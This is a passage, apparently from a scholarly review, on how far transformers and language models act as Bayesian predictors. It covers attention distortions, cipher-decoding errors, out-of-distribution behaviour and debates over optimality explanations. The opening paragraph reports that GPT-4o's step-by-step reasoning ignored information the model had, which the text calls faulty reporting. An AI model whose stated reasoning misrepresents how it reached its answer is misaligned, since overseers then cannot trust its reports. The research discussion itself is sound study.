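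One of these results looks like faulty reporting by the model. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it gave the right answer 9% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed among the unused outputs. When it predicted the next token immediately, it was right 21.4% of the time, and it gave the right answer a probability of 98.7% where the evidence for an involution was strong. The written reasoning evidently didn't use information that the model had. However, this comparison rests on a single prompt template and few examples.

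### Distortions that attention predicts

These failures came as a surprise, and the explanation followed. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, instead derived the form of a distortion from the architecture. They used the Mess3 sources, whose belief states form a fractal in a triangle. Exact updating is sequential, since each new belief depends on the last one. Attention collects information from all earlier positions at once and adds it up. If each symbol can contribute only its own correction to the starting belief π, the best available sum is

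π + Σ [P(state now | symbol at position s) − π], summed over the positions so far

In one version of the source, observing an A raises the probability of the matching state by 0.27, from 0.33 to 0.60. The state may have changed since, so an A one step back contributes 0.55 times as much, an A two steps back 0.55² times as much, and so on. After ten As in a row, adding these contributions raises the probability to 0.92. The exact answer is about 0.82. The sum is too high because it counts each A as separate evidence, although later As mostly repeat what the earlier ones have shown.

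In one-layer transformers, the activations just after attention formed a fractal that closely matched this sum and differed visibly from the exact beliefs. The feed-forward block then transformed it into nearly the shape of the exact beliefs. The network's final predictions would not have revealed the distortion, but the form of the distortion shows how attention combines the evidence.

The formula also predicts when a single attention head should fail. If the hidden state is very likely to change at each step, the factor that was 0.55 becomes negative, so a symbol one step back counts against its matching state and a symbol two steps back counts for it. The weights in an attention head can't be negative, so one head can't reproduce this alternation. Networks with one head did predict worse on such sources, and adding a second head fixed the problem. This is better evidence than the match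 in how quickly attention fades with distance, because Piotrowski and colleagues had noticed that pattern before they derived it. The theory gets the sign wrong for the network's input vectors at the first two positions, and they can't explain why. The overall match also gradually worsens as each symbol becomes stronger evidence for or against its matching state.

### Errors that suit text prediction

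A model may fail at the task a user sets without making an error on the task it was trained for. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived three predictions from the fact that language models learn to predict internet text. Models should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, as already seen in GPT-4's letter counting. They should also do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. Finally, the likelihood of the input should affect performance, but less than the likelihood of the answer does.

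Their argument for the effect of the answer uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, only one output fits the input, so P(output) should make no difference. But if the model's decoding is unreliable, several outputs remain possible, and the prior affects which one the model chooses. Suppose a message decodes to "staz", and the model's noisy decoding favours that over "stay" by 475 to 1. If "stay" is 10,000 times as common in text, the posterior favours "stay" by about 21 to 1. Choosing "stay" lowers the expected loss in training, since most coded messages in ordinary text decode to real words, but it is wrong for a user who really did encode "staz". In terms of the five sources, the prior is correct for the training text and the fault is in the likelihood, because the prior would have no effect if decoding were perfect.

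The results fit the predictions. GPT-4 decoded a cipher with a shift of 13 correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It did much worse with a shift of 2, which is no harder but about 60 times rarer online. When it encoded messages, the gap was smaller, with 21% accuracy for likely inputs and 11% for unlikely ones. This asymmetry helps to rule out the simpler explanation that models struggle with any unusual text. McCoy and colleagues say that their analysis is at Marr's computational level and that the model need not compute a prior and a likelihood separately.

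The pattern of errors can also reveal something about the algorithm. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode words letter by letter, and set out what each possible mechanism would do at every shift from 1 to 25:

- Following the rule exactly would give perfect accuracy everywhere.
- Counting along the alphabet with occasional slips would make accuracy fall as the shift grows. If the model can count in either direction, it should be lowest at 13 and then recover.
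- Memorised examples would produce a peak at 13, by far the most common shift online.
- Reliance on likely answers would favour common words at every shift.

Accuracy fell and then recovered as the shift grew, but it peaked at 13, where it would have been lowest if slips were the only source of error. The models also did better on common words throughout. They therefore seem to combine three of the four mechanisms. The individual mistakes support this. For shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4's wrong letters were often those it would get by counting the shorter distance around the alphabet, but in the wrong direction. With a shift of 4, it spelled out the wrong letters but then gave the right word for 34 of 100 common words, compared with 1 of 100 rare strings. The model was evidently replacing the result of its own steps with a more likely word. It could do the arithmetic, since it was nearly perfect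 on the same task with numbers in place of letters.

### Explaining errors after the fact

Because every predictor is Bayesian for some prior, a theorist can see an error and then choose a prior that makes it optimal. For example, the predictor with fading evidence gives heads a probability of 0.30 after ten heads followed by ten tails. A defender could say that it updates perfectly from a Beta(1, 15.7) prior, which strongly favours tails and also gives 0.30. But that prior implies 0.06 before any flips and 0.30 if the tails come first, whereas the fading predictor gives 0.50 and 0.70. The defender could then switch to a prior in which the coin's bias changes over time, which would explain why order matters. A theorist can also explain errors away by fitting a penalty for computation to the behaviour. Each such change is worth making only if it leads to a new prediction that could fail.

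McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was much more accurate than earlier models on rare tasks but still depended on the likelihood of the answer. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely ones. They attribute the improvement to its training on reasoning and the remaining effect to its training on text, and conclude that a full analysis must consider every kind of optimisation applied to a model. That is sensible, but it means that a large effect, a small one or none at all could each have been attributed to some mixture of the two. Only better performance on unlikely answers would have counted against the explanation, since neither kind of training would explain it. A stricter test would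 be to predict the size of the effect from the amount of each kind of training before running the model.

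## What an optimality account predicts outside the training distribution

The theorem that the Bayesian predictor minimises expected log loss covers only the training distribution, so it does not guarantee that a network close to that predictor in training will stay close to it in new conditions. How reliably the predictor forecasts the network's behaviour there depends on how the new input relates to the training distribution.

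### Three ways for an input to be new

Suppose a network has trained on sequences of 256 coin flips. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 80% of the time. A new sequence may be rare but still come from the training distribution. For example, about one training sequence in 500 has ten heads and ten tails in its first 20 flips. The Bayesian predictor then gives the next flip a 0.5 probability of heads, which is still the best prediction for training sequences that begin this way.

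The source may also have changed, say to a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. Either training coin could have produced the same flips, so Bayes' rule still gives a definite prediction, though not the best one for the new coin.

Finally, the theorem implies nothing about the network's predictions where training did not constrain them. This includes predictions on inputs that never appear in training, such as a coin landing on its edge or a sequence longer than 256 flips. It also includes predictions that follow an input seen in training if the loss skips them.

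Two exactly Bayesian predictors can agree on every training sequence and disagree on an input of this last kind. For example, the earlier network was trained on sequences of ten flips of a coin with a random bias. In predictor A's model, the same coin is used for all later flips, while in predictor B's, a new coin with its own random bias replaces it after the tenth flip. Training sequences end at the tenth flip, so both models give every training sequence the same probability. Both predictors therefore have the lowest possible loss, and more training sequences of the same length could not help to choose between them. After ten heads, A gives heads a probability of 11/12, or 0.92, and B gives 0.5.

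### How a correct account can predict a lasting error

On the 40% coin, each head adds 2 bits to the log odds of the 80% coin and each tail removes 2. Tails are more common, so the odds move towards the 20% coin by 0.4 bits per flip on average, and the predicted probability of heads settles at 0.20. Compared with a predictor that knows the coin, the extra loss per flip approaches

0.4 log₂(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.15 bits

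It stays there however many flips follow, because the prior gives the true bias no weight and evidence cannot raise a probability of zero.

More evidence can make the prediction worse. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) calculate the predicted probability of heads for a fair coin when the prior covers only two coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time. The prediction starts at 0.45. Each flip favours the 60% coin by about 0.1 bits on average, so the average prediction passes the correct value of 0.5 and continues towards 0.6.

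A wrong prior does less harm if it includes the true source. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares two Bayesian predictors on a changed source, one with the training prior and one with the correct prior. Both converge to the true level of uncertainty. The paper's transformers depart from both predictors when the change is large, but training on more tasks brings them closer.

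The Bayesian account can also predict successes that look surprising. Müller and colleagues trained transformers on sine waves and on sloping straight lines, but never on sloped sine waves. Given points from a slightly sloped wave, the transformers predicted a sloped wave. The exact Bayesian predictor did too, because an average of waves and lines can be a sloped wave.

### Markov sources with shared structure

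Feder and Urbanke test how far such predictions hold for sources more complex than coins. Their main sources are Markov chains, each defined by a table with one row of transition probabilities for every symbol. Each sequence comes from a newly drawn table, and the sources differ in how the rows of a table are related:

- **Known pairs.** Each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own chain. The network can learn two 8 × 8 tables instead of one 64 × 64 table.
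- **Hidden pairs.** Each of 16 symbols stands for a pair, but the assignment of symbols to pairs changes with every sequence. The exact Bayesian predictor averages over about 259 million possible assignments.
- **Separate rows.** The 64 rows have nothing in common except how strongly they concentrate on a few symbols.
- **Shared preferences.** Every row is a distorted version of one unknown list of symbol frequencies, so what follows one symbol is evidence about what follows the others.
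- **Unknown family.** The sequence comes from one of the three 64-symbol sources above, and the network has to infer which.

They measured the gap to Bayes at several points in sequences of about 1,000 symbols. The largest gaps, in bits per symbol, were:

| Source | Two-layer network | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Known pairs | 0.124 | 0.049 (4 layers) |
| Hidden pairs | 0.13 | 0.025 (8 layers) |
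| Separate rows | 0.087 | 0.041 (4 layers) |
| Shared preferences | 0.220 | 0.007 (8 layers) |
| Unknown family, first four symbols | 0.020 | 0.008 (4 layers) |

The eight-layer networks also had four times as much training, so depth alone may not explain their advantage. According to the paper's abstract, the largest networks' gaps on hidden structure are below 0.01 bits. For hidden pairs, this is true at the end of the sequence, where the gap is about 0.002 bits, but not after 256 symbols, where it reaches 0.025 bits. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the middle of a sequence is hardest because the evidence about the pairs is neither negligible nor decisive at that point.

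### Four tests beyond the learning curve

They then ran four more tests with the weights fixed. In two, they changed the source, and in the other two, they examined particular predictions on sources from training.

The first change is the shuffling of labels from the discussion of priors, after which the Bayesian predictor goes on treating two values as independent although they no longer are. As a simple example, suppose the next pair is always 00 or 11, with equal probability. Each value on its own looks like a fair coin, so a predictor that treats them as independent gives all four pairs a probability of 1/4 and has a loss of 2 bits. The true uncertainty is 1 bit, and no amount of evidence removes the difference. In general, the extra loss approaches

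H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where U and V are the current values, U′ and V′ are the next ones, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Feder and Urbanke calculated this limit from the test sources alone. It is the 2.237 bits given earlier for the more predictable of two groups of sources, and 0.966 bits for the other. After 1,024 symbols, the two-layer network was close to the exact predictor in both groups.

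The Bayesian account predicted the error the networks eventually settled at better than their error earlier in the sequence. After 32 symbols, the two-layer network's loss was 0.21 bits above the exact predictor's. For four-layer networks, the gap was 0.06 bits.

The second change replaces the transition table for one or both values, in this case after 256 symbols. When both tables changed, the network's loss rose by close to the predicted 0.345 bits. That prediction is twice the rise measured in the same network when one table changed, so it tests whether the rise doubles, not how large it is. The exact predictor's loss on the same sequences rose by 0.355 bits when both tables changed, which is the better comparison.

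The third test looks at predictions made just after a symbol appears for the first time, when the sequence contains no direct evidence of what follows it. With shared preferences, the other rows still help. In one setting, after 64 symbols, the exact predictor's loss was 0.799 bits lower than that of a uniform guess, and the network's was 0.793 bits lower. With separate rows, the other rows contain no useful information, and the network's loss was within about 0.0005 bits of that of a uniform guess. A predictor that used the overall symbol frequencies would have done worse than a uniform guess in this case, by 0.34 bits in one setting.

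The last test measures how much the order of the symbols helps prediction. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on ordinary sequences from the shared-preferences source and another on shuffled copies, which keep the frequencies but destroy the order. If all the rows are identical, order carries no information, and looking for patterns in it slightly raises the loss, as it did for both the exact predictor and the network. Order becomes useful when the rows are more concentrated.

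| Test | Measure, in bits | Exact Bayesian predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, less predictable sources | Extra loss after 1,024 symbols | 1.039 | 1.040 |
| Shuffled labels, more predictable sources | Extra loss after 1,024 symbols | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| New tables for both values | Rise in loss after 1,024 symbols | 0.355 | 0.350 |
| Symbol seen for the first time | Saving over a uniform guess after 64 symbols | 0.799 | 0.793 |
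| Use of order | Saving after 64 symbols | 0.262 | 0.263 |

These are strong results for small networks on known sources. But every test sequence had positive probability under the training prior, so the results don't show what a network does when a sequence has zero probability and Bayes' rule doesn't define a prediction.

### Why positive probability is not enough

In the same paper, one network did not follow the Bayesian predictor, although every sequence was possible in training. Feder and Urbanke switched a coin from 20% heads to 80% after 128 flips. By then, a Bayesian predictor that assumes one of those two coins produced the whole sequence has about 154 bits of evidence for the 20% coin, and it needs roughly another 128 flips to cancel that evidence. The network trained on the two coins changed its prediction on a different schedule. Its loss was 0.17 bits lower than the Bayesian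 predictor's after 228 flips and 0.03 bits higher after 256. For another network of the same design, trained on coins of every bias, the loss stayed within 0.009 bits of that of its own Bayesian predictor.

The difference is probably due to how often balanced sequences occurred in each network's training. With the two training coins, the chance of equal numbers of heads and tails in 256 flips is below one in 10²⁶, and the network trained on about 1.3 million sequences. With coins of every bias, the chance is one in 257. Once the two-coin network had learned to predict 0.20, recording whether the odds were a million to one or far greater would barely have improved its predictions in training, because the distinction only matters when later flips favor the other coin.

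Müller and colleagues saw a similar failure in a transformer trained on functions with a single step up or down. They gave it data that became less and less likely under the prior. Its predictions matched the exact posterior at first, then began to copy the nearest data points, even though the data still had positive probability. Such departures can help. Given more points from a sloped wave, the exact predictor settled on a wrong function, while their network kept predicting the sloped wave.

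Some failures come from the network's architecture rather than from the rarity of the input. Müller and colleagues also gave their network runs of heads from a coin with an unknown bias. A Bayesian predictor becomes more confident as the run grows, but the network's prediction stayed the same. The network had no positional encodings, and its attention took a weighted average of the examples. The average of ten identical examples is the same as the average of one, so the prediction could not depend on the length of the run.

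As with Li and Teng's rare tasks, such failures may not be detectable from the loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, prove this for the hidden-concept model of Xie and colleagues. They make the ideal predictor's final answer wrong on every prompt with a given number of examples and leave its other predictions unchanged. If that number is large enough, such prompts are so rare that the wrong answers add almost nothing to the expected loss.

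### What networks do where training is silent

Müller and colleagues trained 100 small feed-forward networks, differing only in their random seeds, to label the number 0 as class 0 and the number 1 as class 1. The training data contained nothing in between. All the networks learned the two training cases, but they disagreed widely about the numbers between 0 and 1. Adding a little noise to the training inputs made them agree much more closely, because the noise gave those numbers positive probability under the training distribution.

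A network can still behave systematically on inputs that its training data doesn't constrain. Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. No training string begins with a prompt such as "abaa", where an "a" follows a "b". The trained networks completed such prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, compared with 0% before training. Two other versions, trained with extra examples that either encouraged or discouraged this, reached the same test loss but completed the prompts very differently, so the training loss can't explain the 43.7%. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive biases, meaning the tendency of an architecture and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

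In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) made a more specific proposal about such a tendency. They trained 45 two-layer transformers on groups of three symbols. In each group, a "parent" takes the value + or −, and two "children" each copy it with probability p. The three symbols appear in random order. Each of the three contexts had its own six symbols and its own value of p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

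For each network, they chose one context in which they removed the parent from the training loss whenever it came after both children, and prevented later positions from attending to it. The network could still learn what one child implies about the parent in that context, but it was never trained to combine the evidence from two. If p is 0.8, one + child favours a + parent by 4 to 1. Two + children favour it by 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. One child of each value leaves the odds even.

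Mohammadpour and Franke's ideal-learner analysis identifies the beliefs that an optimal predictor has to track in training. It doesn't predict a network's answers in the held-out cases, because those answers don't affect its training loss. They therefore add a hypothesis about representation. If a network represents symbols by their role and value in a similar way across contexts, and combines evidence with one shared mechanism, that mechanism should carry over to the held-out context.

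The networks largely generalized to the held-out cases. Their KL divergence from the exact Bayesian predictions was about ten times the average over all positions, but far below that of a random baseline. The networks correctly predicted that the parent came next. Their main error was being underconfident about its value when two children agreed.

The internal representations help explain both the success and the error. In every context, the symbols' vectors separated parents from children and + from −. Attention roughly averaged the vectors of the two symbols seen so far. The average encoded which value the children favoured, but it was no larger for two agreeing children than for one. The extra confidence after a second agreeing child came mostly from the final layer normalisation. The activations were smaller overall after two children, so normalising them made the same signal stronger.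 In the held-out context, the variance of the activations fell by only 67% as much as in the other contexts, which left the signal too weak.

To check that the networks used this signal, Mohammadpour and Franke changed it after the first child and measured the predictions for both the parent and the other child. If P_parent and P_child are the probabilities that each is +, Bayes' rule requires

2P_child − 1 = (2p − 1)(2P_parent − 1)

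With p = 0.8, raising the parent's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 should raise the child's from 0.5 to 0.68. The two predictions moved together roughly as the formula requires, most accurately when p was 0.9. This is better evidence than a successful probe, because one change to the activations had the right effect on both predictions.

The generalisation was modest, since the networks had already learned the meaning of each child in the held-out context and only had to reuse the way of combining them. Mohammadpour and Franke also evaluated each network every ten training steps and kept the version closest to the exact Bayesian predictions on validation sequences, but they don't specify whether that comparison excluded the held-out cases. If it included them, the choice partly favoured versions that happened to generalise. A further test of the hypothesis would be to train networks in a way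 that prevents them from sharing roles across contexts and check whether the generalisation disappears.

### What an account has to add

Bayes' rule supplies a prediction for a changed source with positive probability, but we need evidence that the network still follows it. A small average gap between the network's predictions and those of Bayes' rule in training is not enough, as the two-coin network shows. It helps to know how often training produced similar evidence, such as similar counts of heads and tails. It also helps to measure the gap at several points along sequences from changed sources, because the predictions can match at the end of a sequence even if they differ widely in the middle.

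Where training placed no constraint, the account also needs a rule for extending the predictor. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, make this addition explicit for instructions that training never paired with the intended task. Their example is "revert", which speakers of Indian English use to mean "reply" but which usually means "undo" in a model's coding data. They assume a fixed rule that extends the evidence from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one. After N examples, the error in the network's answer is then at most

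βe^(−αN) + ε

Here α measures how clearly each example identifies the task, β covers the instruction and other influences that don't grow with N, and ε is the difference between the actual network and the extended Bayesian predictor. Adding examples shrinks the first term but isn't guaranteed to shrink ε.

The first term shrinks only if the misleading evidence stays limited. Suppose an odd instruction counts against the right task by 10 bits and each example counts for it by 2 bits. Six examples are enough to outweigh the instruction. But if every example comes with its own odd instruction that counts against the right task by 3 bits, adding examples makes the answer worse.

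An experiment by Tong and colleagues with the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B fits this distinction. They gave the model addition problems written with the wrong symbol. When every example used ×, the probabilities of the correct digits became steadier as examples accumulated, but when the symbol varied between ×, / and −, the probabilities were still irregular with up to 50 examples. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether these inputs had zero probability in training. They add that an instruction can be so rare in training that the model never learns what it means, which in practice is much the same as the instruction being absent.

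The added assumption needs its own evidence, because different extensions can fit the training data equally well. For example, Agarwal and colleagues' transformers had similar errors on sequences of the training length but very different errors on longer sequences. How long a network is trained can also matter, since some networks generalise to new tasks early in training and later lose the ability. A claim about new conditions therefore has to specify the architecture and the training run as well as the prior.

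Feder and Urbanke suggest that a language model will keep incurring extra loss on unfamiliar text because of the assumptions of its training distribution, however long the prompt is. For their own sources, they could calculate that extra loss in advance. For a language model, one would first have to show that the prior excludes the new source, since a model whose prior includes it could recover with enough evidence.

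## Does showing that behaviour is optimal explain it?

An account that predicts a network's errors on new sources is useful, but it may not explain them. Psychologists and philosophers were arguing about this before language models existed, because Bayesian models of human thinking raise the same problem.

### Three claims about one prediction

Suppose a trained network gives heads a probability of 2/3 after seeing one head. A researcher who calls the network Bayesian might mean only that this matches the optimal prediction for coins of every bias. The researcher might also mean that the network makes this prediction because it is optimal, or that the network computes it by applying Bayes' rule to a range of hypotheses about the coin.

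Evidence for one of these claims needn't be evidence for the others. The coin network predicts ten flips in each sequence, so a table with 55 entries, one for each possible pair of running totals, could supply every prediction. If training had produced such a table, the predictions would match the optimum because training favours the optimum, but no part of the network would apply Bayes' rule. Conversely, a program written to apply Bayes' rule perfectly would still predict badly if it were given the wrong prior.

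Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, give an example from psychology. A person sorts bars into two equally common categories, short and long. Short bars average 10 cm and long bars 12 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in each category. To make as few mistakes as possible, the person should classify every bar over 11 cm as long and the rest as short. A program that calculates the posterior probability of each category would give the same answers as one that compares each bar's length with 11 cm.

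The program with the fixed cut-off shows why near-optimal behaviour isn't enough to infer how a system calculates its answers. Zednik and Jäkel quote a 2006 paper in which Ma and colleagues made this inference. They reasoned that because people's behaviour is close to optimal Bayesian inference, neurons must represent probability distributions and combine them by something close to Bayes' rule. In *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, Williams and Drayson separate black-box models, which cover only the relation between inputs and outputs, from mechanistic ones, which make claims about what happens in between.

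We can sometimes tell the two programs apart by changing the problem. If we learn that short bars are now nine times as common as long ones, the best cut-off moves to 12.1 cm. The program that uses Bayes' rule needs only the new prior to adjust, while the other keeps using 11 cm until somebody works out a new cut-off for it.

### What "because it is optimal" requires

The philosopher David Danks pointed out in 2008 that people might act optimally through historical accident, or because they have no other options. According to Danks, as restated in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026), an explanation has to establish that some aspect of thinking is X, that X is optimal, and that it is X because X is optimal. Psychologists usually establish the first two claims and rely on plausibility for the third.

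Danks and Eberhardt (2009), in *Explaining norms and norms explained*, argued that Oaksford and Chater's Bayesian account of human reasoning doesn't show that the Bayesian norm played any causal role in producing the behaviour. They also argued that Bayesian inference has no uncontroversial, independent justification as the norm. For a network trained on log loss, the second objection mostly goes away, because the proof that the Bayesian predictor has the lowest expected loss doesn't depend on any view about what is rational.

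The causal worry is also easier to deal with, because anyone with a modest computer can retrain a small network, while nobody can rerun human evolution with a different environment. Training changes the weights, which an optimum can't do by itself. So "because it is optimal" means roughly that if a different prediction had been optimal, training would have led to that one instead.

Feder and Urbanke's two coin networks passed a test of this kind, since each learned the prior it was trained on. A researcher could also keep the coins and change the objective. Suppose the score for each prediction is its absolute distance from the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best output after one head is then 1, with an expected error of 1/3, compared with 4/9 for an output of 2/3. If a network trained this way still output 2/3, something other than the objective would have to explain it.

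Danks's "no other options" has a counterpart in networks. Müller and colleagues trained transformers without positional encodings, so these networks ignore the order of their examples. Ignoring order is optimal for exchangeable data, but the designers built it in. If someone retrained such a network on flips from a dealer who keeps swapping coins, it would still ignore the order, even though that would no longer be optimal.

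Raventós and colleagues' regression networks are a harder case. With enough training tasks, they matched the optimum for new tasks. But success on new tasks never affected their weights, so training can't have selected the behaviour for being optimal on them. Any other proposed cause, such as a preference for simpler solutions, needs separate evidence.

### When nobody can retrain the model

The same test is impractical for a large language model because its training text is vast and often undisclosed, and repeating a full training run would be extremely expensive. Researchers have to rely on differences that already exist in the text, as McCoy and colleagues did when they compared a common cipher shift, 13, with a rare one, 2.

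That comparison is a natural experiment, so the two shifts may differ in ways besides how common they are. A shift of 13 is its own inverse, so encoding and decoding are the same operation, and that alone might make it easier for a model. Training two small models on texts that differ only in which shift is common would separate the explanations, but one would still have to argue that the result carries over to a large model.

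Showing that behaviour is optimal explains less when a model has been further trained on other objectives. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a model that is nearly certain of heads forecasts the odds badly, but its behaviour is optimal for guessing the outcome correctly as often as possible. A theorist who can choose the objective after seeing the model's behaviour can call either near-certainty or a 75% prediction optimal.

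### Just-so stories

Bowers and Davis made this criticism of Bayesian psychology in their 2012 paper *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, whose title refers to Kipling's children's stories about how animals got their features. They argued that theorists can adjust priors, likelihoods and the penalties for errors in so many arbitrary ways that almost any behaviour comes out as nearly optimal. They added that the resulting theories rarely predict better than simpler ones that assume people are reasonably good at the task but not optimal.

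Such adjustments are easy to make in the bar example. Suppose a person switches from "short" to "long" at 12 cm instead of 11. An ideal observer would do the same if it believed that short bars were about 7.4 times as common, or if it found the "long" button awkward to reach and treated pressing it as about three-quarters as bad as a mistake. A theorist could also say that short objects are more common in everyday life, or could give up on optimality and add a constant error. Zednik and Jäkel call such changes tweaks and say that psychology has no accepted standard for when to use which.

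Still, a further experiment can rule out some of these explanations. Swapping the two buttons should move the cut-off to 10 cm if the cause is the awkward button, but leave it at 12 cm if the person believes that short bars are more common.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the charge confuses a framework with the models built in it. They compared the framework to the germ theory of disease, which no experiment could directly refute, although experiments can refute a claim about what causes a particular disease. They also said that modellers seldom aim to show that people are optimal, and instead use optimality as a tool. In their view, the content of a Bayesian model is its description of the problem people are solving.

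They pointed out that rival models have just as much freedom, but that it is harder to see. For example, people recognise common words more easily, and the effect follows the logarithm of the word's frequency. Some neural-network models of reading set each word's starting activation in proportion to that logarithm only because this fits the data. Norris's Bayesian model of reading explains the effect by treating a word's frequency as its prior probability.

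Bowers and Davis (2012) replied by quoting Norris, who wrote that his model's behaviour follows entirely from the assumption that readers approximate optimal decision makers. That sounds like a claim about optimality itself, even if modellers usually mean something else, as Griffiths and colleagues say. The disagreement matters less when modellers measure their assumptions beforehand, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) did. They collected real figures for the everyday quantities they asked people to predict, and derived the model's predictions from those figures.

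In another defence, Zednik and Jäkel argue that different tweaks suggest different mechanisms, which experiments on behaviour or the brain can rule out. A tweak loses support if it leads to a refuted mechanism. This defence is limited because, by their own argument, many algorithms fit the same ideal observer, so a theorist whose preferred algorithm fails can switch to another and keep the tweak.

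Small networks almost automatically meet the standard that assumptions be measured. Researchers can still choose which optimum to compare the network with, and can fit complexity penalties afterwards. Nobody can look up a large language model's prior, so researchers studying one regain nearly all of their freedom to choose assumptions.

### Leaving out the mechanism

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment*, criticised the view that rational principles can explain behaviour with no reference to mental processes or the brain. They called this view Bayesian Fundamentalism and compared it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that refused to discuss what goes on inside the head. They argued that ignoring data about processes leaves Bayesian models badly underconstrained, and that most modellers don't measure the environments they assume. In their view, Bayes'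 rule itself is trivial, and the substantive assumptions are in the choice of hypotheses and of approximation. Modellers often don't specify which of those assumptions are claims about the mind and which are there to make the program run.

Chater and colleagues replied that the fundamentalists Jones and Love described do not exist. Zednik and Jäkel agree that the position is a straw man, since many Bayesian modellers also propose algorithms and look for them in the brain. They concede that there were few finished examples of such work outside perception, simple decisions and category learning. In their response to the commentaries, *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), Jones and Love again contrasted Fundamentalism with a Bayesian Enlightenment, which combines rational and mechanistic considerations.

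Researchers who study networks have less excuse for leaving out the mechanism, because they can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and run the network again. But the complaint about unclear commitments applies fully to them. For example, the rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted to language models gives older evidence less weight. This could reflect the models' prior or a limit on their memory, and it would be a mistake to treat the fitted number as an explanation before deciding which.

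### When Bayes' rule is too expensive to follow

Some inference problems are so large that no brain or network could plausibly follow Bayes' rule exactly. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of smell. People can recognise at least 1,000 odours, and if each of 1,000 odours may be present or absent, there are about 10³⁰¹ combinations to weigh. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a match with the optimum can't mean that people calculate it, and that it should lead researchers to look for approximations that run in a reasonable time.

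Johan Kwisthout, Iris van Rooij and colleagues object that calling inference "approximately" Bayesian doesn't solve the problem by itself. Exact Bayesian inference is intractable in general, which means that, on standard assumptions in computer science, no method stays fast as the problems grow. Approximating the answer to a guaranteed accuracy is also intractable in general. Modellers therefore have to specify what makes their particular problem easier than the general one.

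The optimal predictions for a network's training data can be impractical to compute. Suppose each training sequence gives the product of two 300-digit prime numbers and then the smaller of the two. The product determines the smaller prime, so the exact Bayesian predictor gives its digits a probability of 1. No known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. A rough approximation would be hardly easier, because a network that gave the right prime even a 1% chance would produce it after about 100 guesses, and a quick division would confirm it. The theorem about log loss still holds for this source, but it doesn't describe anything that training will produce.

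Experiments that compare a network with the exact Bayesian answer use problems where inference is tractable, because the experimenters had to compute that answer themselves. The close matches therefore come from a selected group of problems. They are weak evidence about ordinary text, where some predictions may depend on inferences with no known shortcut.

### A guide in the search for mechanisms

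Zednik and Jäkel hold that an optimal model suggests where to look for a mechanism but does not establish what the mechanism is. Researchers often start by assuming that the system follows the steps the theorist used to define the optimum. They also borrow algorithms from statistics and machine learning, then use what is known about memory or neurons to rule out implausible candidates.

In 2010, Sanborn and colleagues compared three algorithms that approximate the same Bayesian model of how people sort objects into categories. The evidence favoured a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of possible groupings and updates it as each object arrives. The order of the objects affects how this algorithm sorts them, as it does for people. The researchers used the optimal model to identify candidate algorithms, and people's departures from it, such as this order effect, to help choose among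 them.

An approximation to Bayesian inference need not look Bayesian. Griffiths and colleagues cite work showing that a person could approximate Bayes' rule by storing past examples and recalling those most similar to the present case. The stored examples serve as the prior, and their similarity to the present case serves as the likelihood. Suppose someone remembers four coins, which landed heads 30%, 50%, 50% and 90% of the time. After a new coin lands heads once, weighting each remembered coin by its probability of landing heads gives a probability of about 0.64 that the next flip will also be heads.

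Much of the research inside networks has also looked for structures and algorithms that researchers already knew. Shai and colleagues looked for belief states because the theory of optimal prediction uses them, and found them. For regression, researchers compared transformers with gradient descent and Newton's method, which are both standard tools. Zednik and Jäkel warn that this kind of search is biased towards the tools researchers already have. Hagiwara's most accurate network probably used a method he couldn't identify, which suggests that the right algorithm may not be in any textbook.

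Fleig-Goldstein argues that optimal models can supply evidence as well as ideas. He compares them to Newton's method of working out what motion each kind of force would produce, then using the results to infer forces from the motions of the planets. On this view, the gaps between the ideal and the observed behaviour point to some further detail, which goes into the next model, and the remaining gaps point to another. The method requires some idea of how each constraint would change the behaviour. Piotrowski and colleagues had this because they could derive from the structure of attention how the beliefs it computes should differ from the exact ones.

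### Complementary accounts, or a redescription?

Griffiths and colleagues compare a Bayesian model to the theory of aerodynamics. An aerodynamic account of how a bird flies and an account of its muscles and bones can both be right, and it would be odd to reject one because the other fits the data better. Supporters of this view regard Bayesian models and neural networks as complementary in the same way. The Bayesian model describes the problem and its ideal solution, and the network may be a mechanism that approximates that solution.

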